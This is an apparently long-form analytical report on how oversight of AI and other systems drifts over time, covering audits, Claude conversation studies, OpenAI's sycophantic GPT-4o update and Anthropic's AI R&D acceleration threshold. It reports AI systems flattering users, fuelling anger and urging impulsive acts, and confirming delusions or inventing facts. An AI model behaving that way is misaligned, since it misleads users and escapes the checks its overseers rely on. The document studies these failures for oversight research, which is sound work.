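Feedback can also affect how people respond. Participants in the dot experiments never learned whether their answers were right. In searches for rare targets, such as tumours on scans, studies usually find that people become less willing to report a target and so miss more of them. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people who look for cancerous cells in blood samples, feedback after each answer can determine whether this effect or the one seen in the dot experiments occurs. Many real checks involve very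 rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

A caseworker who wrongly confirms a suspension may get no feedback, because the appeal goes to someone else months later. It is therefore hard to predict from these experiments whether a particular office's reviewers will become stricter or more lenient, but the experiments are a good reason to measure reviewers' standards over time.

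Replacing human reviewers with software wouldn't necessarily help. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network developed the opposite bias from the students, recognising every item in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. It was far simpler than current language models, so the figure may not apply to them.

### O-ring damage before the Challenger launch

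Laboratory participants judge pennies and dots for about an hour, without colleagues or any risk to their careers. In her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a whole organisation's standard shifted over several years.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design didn't allow for any O-ring damage, but the engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint still had enough margin, partly because there was a second ring behind the first. When later flights came back with more damage, they could compare it with damage they had already accepted.

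Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People in an organisation come to treat a departure from their original standard as normal because they have accepted similar departures before without disaster. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules. They investigated the damage, documented their reasoning and formally accepted the risk before the next flight, but each decision to fly became part of the case for the next one.

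On the evening before the launch, with unusually cold weather forecast, some engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did recommend against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's management withdrew the recommendation. The discussion about temperature had concentrated on flights with O-ring damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found damage on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above, but on all four of the colder ones. Comparing all the flights before the launch would have shown the danger much more clearly.

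Before the Challenger disaster, people accepted more O-ring damage from flight to flight, until an unusually cold morning showed how small the safety margin was. Each flight used new O-rings, so the risk did not build up in the hardware itself. The case is therefore good evidence that a standard can drift even when every review takes place, but weaker evidence about risks that grow by themselves.

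Vaughan used historical ethnography. Vaughan wasn't present at the decisions but reconstructed them from interviews and a very large archive of NASA documents. This method can show what the engineers knew at each point and what reasons they gave, but not what they would have done if the worst damage had appeared on the second flight. An experiment can compare gradual and sudden change by assigning people to them at random, but it loses the deadlines, hierarchy and years of shared experience that were part of the engineers' work.

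Like the earlier case reports, Vaughan's study starts from a disaster, so it can't show how common normalization of deviance is. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that NASA had similarly come to accept strikes by falling foam over time, but that makes only two cases in one agency.

### A stress test with simulated managers

Before the Challenger disaster, some people saw the danger but couldn't stop the launch. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examine the same difficulty in AI governance. They tested NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework in a fictional consumer lending business.

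The test used a language model, GPT-5.5, instead of human participants. It played four roles: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the "system owner" responsible for the AI system. In each role, it had to explain how it would use the framework to deal with one of three problems. Some versions involved a conventional model that scores loan risk, and others involved an AI assistant that helps staff decide on loans. A language model scored the 120 responses.

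One problem was workflow drift and overreliance, in which staff gradually change how they use the system and depend on it too much. The scorer judged whether each response would improve governance, for example by getting a warning to someone who could act on it, and whether it would plausibly reduce the risk.

| Problem | Judged to improve governance | Judged to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| A borderline loan refusal with a weak justification | 16 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
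| An apparent disparity affecting a protected group | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Workflow drift and overreliance | 13 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

None of the 20 responses to workflow drift in the AI assistant met the standard for reducing risk. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that an apparent disparity gets a stronger response because legal and compliance departments have familiar procedures for it, but none for drift. The difference between drift and the borderline refusal (3 versus 7) could be due to chance.

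The prompt told the simulated managers about the drift, so they didn't have to detect it. All 120 responses received full marks for understanding the problem, but this shows only that the model could read its instructions. The test examines whether a person who already knows about a gradual change can get it corrected, so it can't show whether real managers would notice one.

Role made a large difference here. The scorer judged that all 30 responses from the top executive would improve governance, compared with 18 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a response needed a connection to someone with authority and executives already have authority. Simons and Broniatowski therefore interpret the result as showing where authority lies, not who reasons best. They limit their claims to this simulation's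 outputs and recommend repeating the test with real people and teams.

The test suggests a plausible hypothesis but isn't evidence of what happens in companies. The hypothesis does fit the earlier cases. In the benefits office, a caseworker may be the first to see that colleagues now confirm every ranking without opening the file. The director could order them to stop, but may see only a monthly report showing that the backlog has shrunk.

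### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides evidence from real audits. Under it, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

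The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require auditors to compare results with earlier years. If the ratio for women starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.03 a year, it will be 0.80 after five years, and every audit will have met the law. The employer only has to publish a summary of the most recent audit, so each summary can replace the last one. An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a decline at one of them.

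Few employers published even one audit. A research team led by Lucas Wright reported in 2024 that student investigators had checked 391 employers' websites and found audit reports from 18. Thirteen had posted the notice that tells candidates about the tool. The team called the absence of a report "null compliance" because it doesn't prove a violation. The law applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or can override human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does.

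A tool can come to meet this definition gradually. When an employer buys a tool, recruiters may treat its ranking as one factor among many. Three years later, they may follow the ranking almost every time. The tool may then fall under the law, but nobody has made a decision that would prompt the employer to order an audit.

Another team, led by Lara Groves, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that make the tools. Interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools it covers until most companies considered theirs exempt.

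New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The results could differ this much without any change at the companies. A regulator that overlooks missing audits is unlikely to notice a slow trend in the audits it has.

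### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is more demanding. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which rely on AI to recommend and remove content. They must assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to children and elections. They must also pay an independent firm to audit their compliance with the act. The first audit reports became public in late 2024.

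For these audits too, the act requires no comparison of risks with earlier years. Article 37 lists what an audit report must contain, including the methods, the main findings and an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is less than positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The next auditor can check whether it followed them. This gives the audits some continuity, but only for faults that an auditor has already identified.

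Suppose a video platform's recommendation system shows teenagers slightly more dieting videos each year. Each year, the auditor checks whether the platform assessed its risks carefully that year and took reasonable measures against them. The platform could pass every time. An auditor who compared five years of figures might reach a different conclusion, and nothing in the act prevents auditors from making that comparison.

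The act requires platforms to publish their risk assessments and audit reports, which makes it easier for the European Commission or an outside researcher to compare them across years. But platforms may remove confidential information from the published versions, and the act requires them to keep the documents behind each risk assessment for only three years. A researcher who wanted to trace a change over a decade might find the yearly conclusions but not the measurements.

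The act also has stricter rules on independence than New York's law. An auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The ten-year limit should keep auditors from becoming too close to their clients, but it also makes slow change harder to detect, because the new firm does not know how the platform used to work unless it studies the old files.

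### Audits as a show of compliance

Some critics think audits can do more for an organisation's reputation than for the people at risk. The accounting scholar Michael Power made a general version of this argument in the 1990s, describing audits as "rituals of verification". Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a formal model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* to show how this could happen with AI even if everyone behaves rationally.

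In one model, a vendor decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. Customers won't buy the system unless it meets a minimum standard of openness, such as having the right documents. The vendor pays a penalty only if someone can produce evidence of harm. The vendor therefore meets only the minimum standard, because more openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. The customer could monitor the system and collect evidence, but has little reason to do so if changing vendors is so expensive that the vendor can ignore complaints.

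Burnat and Davidson illustrate the mechanism with hypothetical numbers. The probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When switching is expensive, the vendor reduces it to 37%. When switching is cheaper, the customer monitors more and the vendor reduces it to 27%. The vendor's documents are equally good in both cases, so checking them wouldn't reveal the difference.

The cost of switching is fixed in the model, but in the benefits office it would probably rise with each change, since going back gets harder over time. If so, the vendor's reasons to prevent harm would weaken year by year while its paperwork stayed in order. Burnat and Davidson don't prove this, but it follows naturally from their mechanism.

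Defenders of audits can reply that the problem is weak audits, and the same model supports them. If independent auditors have strong enough rights to inspect the system, the vendor has to take harm seriously no matter how dependent the customer is, because the evidence no longer comes from the vendor or the customer. In the numerical example, strong audit rights reduce the probability of harm to zero. The interviews in New York also support this reply. The auditors complained mainly about access to data and about who may call themselves an auditor, and a better law could address both.

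The reply is convincing for harm that an auditor would recognise on sight, but less so for gradual change. The model represents audit rights as a single number and is built on the assumption that more auditing produces more evidence of the harm. But an auditor's independence and access don't determine what the auditor compares. If the audit checks whether this year's system meets this year's standard, an honest auditor with full access could pass the benefits office every year while the unreviewed share rose from 10% to 46%.

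Comparison over time also requires consistent measurements. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the AI auditing company Eticas, report in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that at least 74 different classifications of AI risk exist, which makes it hard for regulators to compare audits of different providers. Eticas has an interest in promoting its own classification, but the problem is real. It also affects audits of a single system if the operator changes auditors or the auditor changes its categories.

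A severity grade can hide a trend. One example uses published results on how often an old version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses it had received in a conversation. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no examples of the model revealing an address, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. Eticas converts such rates into severity levels from 0 to 5. A rate of 51% is level 4, and level 5 starts at 60%, so a rise from 51% to 59% over a year would not change the level.

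Eticas has since broadened and renamed this risk category, so an audit under the new version might not measure quite the same thing. To address this, the company records which version of the classification each audit used. A later auditor can then repeat the old test on the current system and compare the two rates.

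## What observation of AI systems in use has shown

An auditor can repeat an old test on a new system, but can study how people used the old system only if someone kept the records. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations with Claude, its AI assistant, for a limited time. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions could therefore examine one recent week of these conversations in detail, but had to use a less typical set to trace the trend over a year.

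### Rare effects in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* defines an assistant as disempowering a user to the extent that it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, or leads the user to judgements or actions that don't fit the user's own values. For example, a user might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature against their own convictions, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

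A transcript seldom shows what users really value or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly disempower the user. They rated each conversation on three scales, each starting at "none".

| Type of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | The AI leaves a small factual error uncorrected | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or provides invented information |
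| Distorted value judgements | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user asks for direction on minor decisions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

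They also rated four circumstances that could make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis.

AI models rated the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a model's "moderate" as agreeing with a human's "severe".

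The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The most common severe type, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe types each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300. At a rate of 0.076%, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort reality.

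A compliance check on a small sample could easily miss severe distortion of reality. A reviewer who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47% chance of finding none. The average also hides large differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

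To measure the trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They applied the same model and instructions to every month, so the standard could not shift as it did for the students who judged coloured dots. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm, such as users regretting that they had sent a message Claude had written, rose in the summer and fell again towards the end of the period.

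The researchers considered several explanations for the rise. Users talked about personal matters more often as the year went on, but the rate also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. People may also have become more willing to tell an AI about their problems.

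The most awkward possibility is that the people who rate conversations changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 400 are complaints about failed tasks and another 40 have disempowerment potential. If a better model then eliminates the failed tasks, users rate only 600 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 4% to 6.7% although there are still 40 of them. The researchers can't rule this out, so the rise they found among rated conversations may not extend to Claude's use as a whole. Anthropic could find out by repeating the random December sample every few months.

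Even such a series would miss the build-up in one person's life, because the researchers analysed each conversation separately. Someone who asks Claude every evening whether a partner is trustworthy would appear as hundreds of unrelated users, most with mild ratings. Li and colleagues' "trajectory neglect" therefore applies to this study too, despite its size. The study did find change within single conversations. In most groups of conversations with potential to distort reality, the distortion grew as the exchange went on, while the other two types usually stayed at the same level.

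Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief were also more satisfied than average, while those who had acted against their own values were less satisfied, often because they already regretted it. A company that trains a model to earn thumbs-up ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer and help to steer training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

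### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. For this update, the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

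An update of this kind usually contains many small changes. OpenAI tests them separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before release. This time the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal (the score that training pushes a model to increase), which had been limiting sycophancy.

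The formal argument that changes can be harmless separately but harmful together suggests testing the whole system after each change, and OpenAI did test the whole system. The combined model generally did well in the company's tests of behaviour, and it went through safety tests that mostly concern malicious users. A small number of real users tried it and seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The trial measured whether users were pleased, and people often enjoy being agreed with, so a larger trial would probably have produced the same misleading result.

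Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". As before the Challenger launch, people with a vague but correct worry had no numbers to set against those in favour of going ahead.

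OpenAI saw the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had been available to a very large number of people; OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. The company's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

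The case has two weaknesses as evidence about gradual change. First, all the changes arrived in one release, so users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. Fewer people might have complained if OpenAI had spread the same shift over five updates, but nobody has tested that. Second, the new feedback signal may have caused most of the sycophancy by itself, rather than in combination with the other changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give measurements of sycophancy for each change.

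OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to those it runs before release. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

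These measures deal well with the failure that had just happened. Whether they would catch a slower failure depends on whether OpenAI compares the new test scores with a fixed pass mark or with the previous version's scores. OpenAI doesn't explain which it does.

### Detection rates without the AI

OpenAI still had the old model and could restore it in a day. Restoring a skill that people had lost through working with AI would take much longer. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can watch the video and point out suspicious spots. Doctors' work is commonly measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

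In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

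Detecting the decline required records of the doctors' results without AI from both before and after its introduction. A check on the software would have missed it, because an assessor tests detection with the software switched on. A single check on the doctors would also have missed it, because a detection rate of 22.4% is worrying only when compared with the earlier 28.4%, and on its own could simply mean that fewer patients had adenomas.

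The fall in this comparison could have other explanations. The study did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the patients and the season may have differed. The periods were short and the study covered one country. The association remained after adjusting for other factors, but the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. Comparing two periods also can't show whether the rate fell gradually or would have continued to fall.

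A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

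| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies below that interval, so a loss as large as the one in Poland seems unlikely among these six doctors, at least for polyps of this size.

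The two studies can still both be right. The software didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian clinics removed the software for the last phase, whereas in Poland it stayed in routine use, so a doctor might have worked with it the day before an examination without it. The Norwegian measure would also miss a doctor who had started to overlook only the smallest adenomas. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

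AI may also have the opposite effect on beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that Polish trainees who learned with AI did better in their later examinations, though the study included only six doctors. The evidence as a whole doesn't establish that working with AI generally makes doctors worse at working without it. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring the effect.

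Measuring such a loss is hard, though, because individual doctors' results vary a lot. In Norway, one experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% between the first and last phase, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. If a doctor with a true rate of 30% does 100 examinations in each of two periods, chance alone can easily move the rate by up to 13 points. A hospital that watched each doctor separately would therefore struggle to detect a six-point loss. The benefits office would have the same difficulty if it occasionally asked its caseworkers to rank claims by hand.

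### A threshold for the speed of progress

The Polish hospitals, OpenAI and the researchers who studied Claude's conversations had no rule for how much change was too much. Anthropic has such a rule for a different trend, the speed at which its own models improve. If AI does more and more of the work of developing AI, each model may help build the next one faster, which would leave people less time to find and correct dangers.

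Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. For the threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution explains the speed-up, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

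A company can check a threshold for dangerous abilities by testing its best current model. That test shows how capable the model is, but not how quickly the company got there. To check a threshold for the speed of progress, Anthropic has to compare two rates, using the older one as a fixed baseline.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the company's progress and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current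 acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR drew one trend line through the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one through later scores. The ratio of the slopes depends on several choices. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes earlier estimates by Anthropic, in which moving the bend in the line by one model more than doubled the result. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) found that the data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration.

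| How the acceleration was estimated | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, earlier data, bend at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, earlier data, bend at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| dprkay, one jump and then a steeper line | 1.63 |

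All of these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. But four of the five single figures are below the threshold of 2, one is far above it, and both of METR's ranges include it. METR also lists reasons why its figure could be too high, such as an unusually slow period before October 2025. The benchmarks are becoming less informative as models approach the top scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

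A change of pace also takes time to detect. The index rose by about 15 points a year at the old pace and about 29 at the new one. One month after the change, the latest model would be only about 1 point above the old trend. That would be weak evidence of a change, because dprkay noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points in METR's graph between what appear to be two versions of the same model. After six months the difference would be about 7 points and much easier to see, but by then the company would have made about a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

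### Just under two

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR could also access, and gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

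From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and in that sense Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then.

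The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance and is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Yet a compliance check for whether the factor has reached 2 would pass 1.97. The same would happen in the benefits office if the limit was 15% and a monthly count put the unreviewed share at 14.9%. The director could truthfully report that the office was within its limit, and nobody would learn how close it was.

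METR (2026) had raised a related concern in May, when it reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed with the section's conclusion but found that the section didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do the research alone. METR asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic had updated the threshold, a policy change listed in its *Risk Report* (2026), so the February and August reports applied slightly different standards.

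In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought after reading it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

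The words "or expect" in the policy allowed Anthropic to base its declaration on a forecast. A rule that counted only observed progress would have left Anthropic arguing about whether 1.9 is close enough to 2 while its models kept improving. A forecast lets a company act before it crosses a threshold, which is valuable when measurements lag behind events. It also gives the company more discretion, since a more cautious forecaster could have reached the same conclusion in the summer. If METR is right that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by mid-July, the declaration may have come almost four months late.

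### How much of the trend outsiders can see

Readers have to take most of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report and, METR writes, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a leading company speeds up its research. Anthropic did at least let METR disclose that the redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress.

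*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR had limited access and couldn't freely use the unreleased models. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor in this position can report a trend only as long as the company lets it see the data.

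Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of Anthropic's released models alone could still be read as steady progress with one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the graph includes models that Anthropic was using internally. Mowshowitz also lists Anthropic's estimates, which rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 before METR arrived at 1.9. Anyone who saw only the latest figure would have missed this rise.

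The speed of progress may also be a late sign of change. Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A model's capability depends on computing power and better methods, and computing power is growing no faster than before. If computing power used to contribute 40% of the progress and better methods 60%, then doubling the total requires the contribution from methods to rise from 60 to 160, about 2.7 times its previous level.

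Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If their work and these experiments matter equally, then in Cotra's model their work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about seven times. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, although METR has found such self-reports hard to calibrate.

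These numbers are rough and depend on a deliberately simple model. If they are even approximately right, Anthropic's researchers had already handed over a large part of their daily work to AI before the models' improvement approached the factor of 2 in the company's policy. An indicator of how the work was being done could have given an earlier warning.

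## What to measure: indicators of a system's structural state

Like Anthropic, the benefits office needs figures on how its work is being done, because an accuracy test can miss a change in structural state.

An indicator is a number that someone records regularly because it tends to change with something harder to observe. The eight indicators below cover most of a system's structural state.

| Group | Indicator | Data source | Sign of trouble | Evidence so far |
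|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Share of decisions that take effect without review | Decision logs | Rises | Measured for coding agents |
| Authority | Breadth of permissions | Settings and access lists | Widens | Measured for coding agents |
| Correction | How often people overrule the system | Review records and planted errors | Falls faster than the system's errors do | Measured for coding agents |
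| Correction | Share of decisions someone can trace | A sample of old decisions | Falls | Defined only |
| Dependence | Functions that rely on one supplier | Contracts and software inventories | Rises | Defined and simulated |
| Dependence | Staff able to do the task unaided | Tests without AI | Falls | Measured for doctors |
| Reversibility | Time to return to manual work | Drills | Rises | Defined only |
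| Reversibility | Cost of returning to manual work | Drills and budgets | Rises | Defined only |

### Authority

The best data on authority come from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, at first asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Part of the difference may be because people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

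Users can also approve a whole type of command in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% had allowed every command outright, but another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything, so their rules were nearly as broad in practice.

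A count of permissions is misleading, because one rule that lets an agent run Python gives it more power than fifty rules that let it read files. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, sorts tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. It also separates tools for one narrow purpose from general ones such as a web browser.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, go further and propose weights for use in banks. A tool that reads internal data counts 0.5, one that makes reversible changes counts 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, counts 5. They cap the total at 20 and combine it with a score from 1 to 10 for potential harm and a score from 1 to 5 for autonomy:

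risk score = 0.6 × (harm × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools.

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank, one agent searches documents with 60 read-only tools. With a harm score of 2 and an autonomy score of 1, it gets an overall score of 9.2, which puts it in the lowest of three risk tiers. That seems right, but an agent with the same two scores and four tools for wiring money also gets 9.2, and it would stay in the lowest tier until someone remembered to raise its harm score. The autonomy scale is also too coarse to show slow change. At level 4, people handle exceptions and nobody reviews routine actions, a description that could fit the benefits office at both 10% and 46%. The weights are design choices that Narayanan and Nagaraj have not calibrated with data from real banks.

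More authority isn't necessarily a bad sign. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so a well-run office might raise its unreviewed share on purpose. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, says an organisation should record who decided on each extension of authority. If the office also keeps the permission list from the first day, it has a fixed baseline for measuring later changes.

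### Correction

The unreviewed share understates a system's authority when people approve decisions without examining them. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

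An automatic checker stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make the checker the default. The testers also weren't working on projects of their own that a mistake could damage. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the checker still misses 11%, but accepts that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps.

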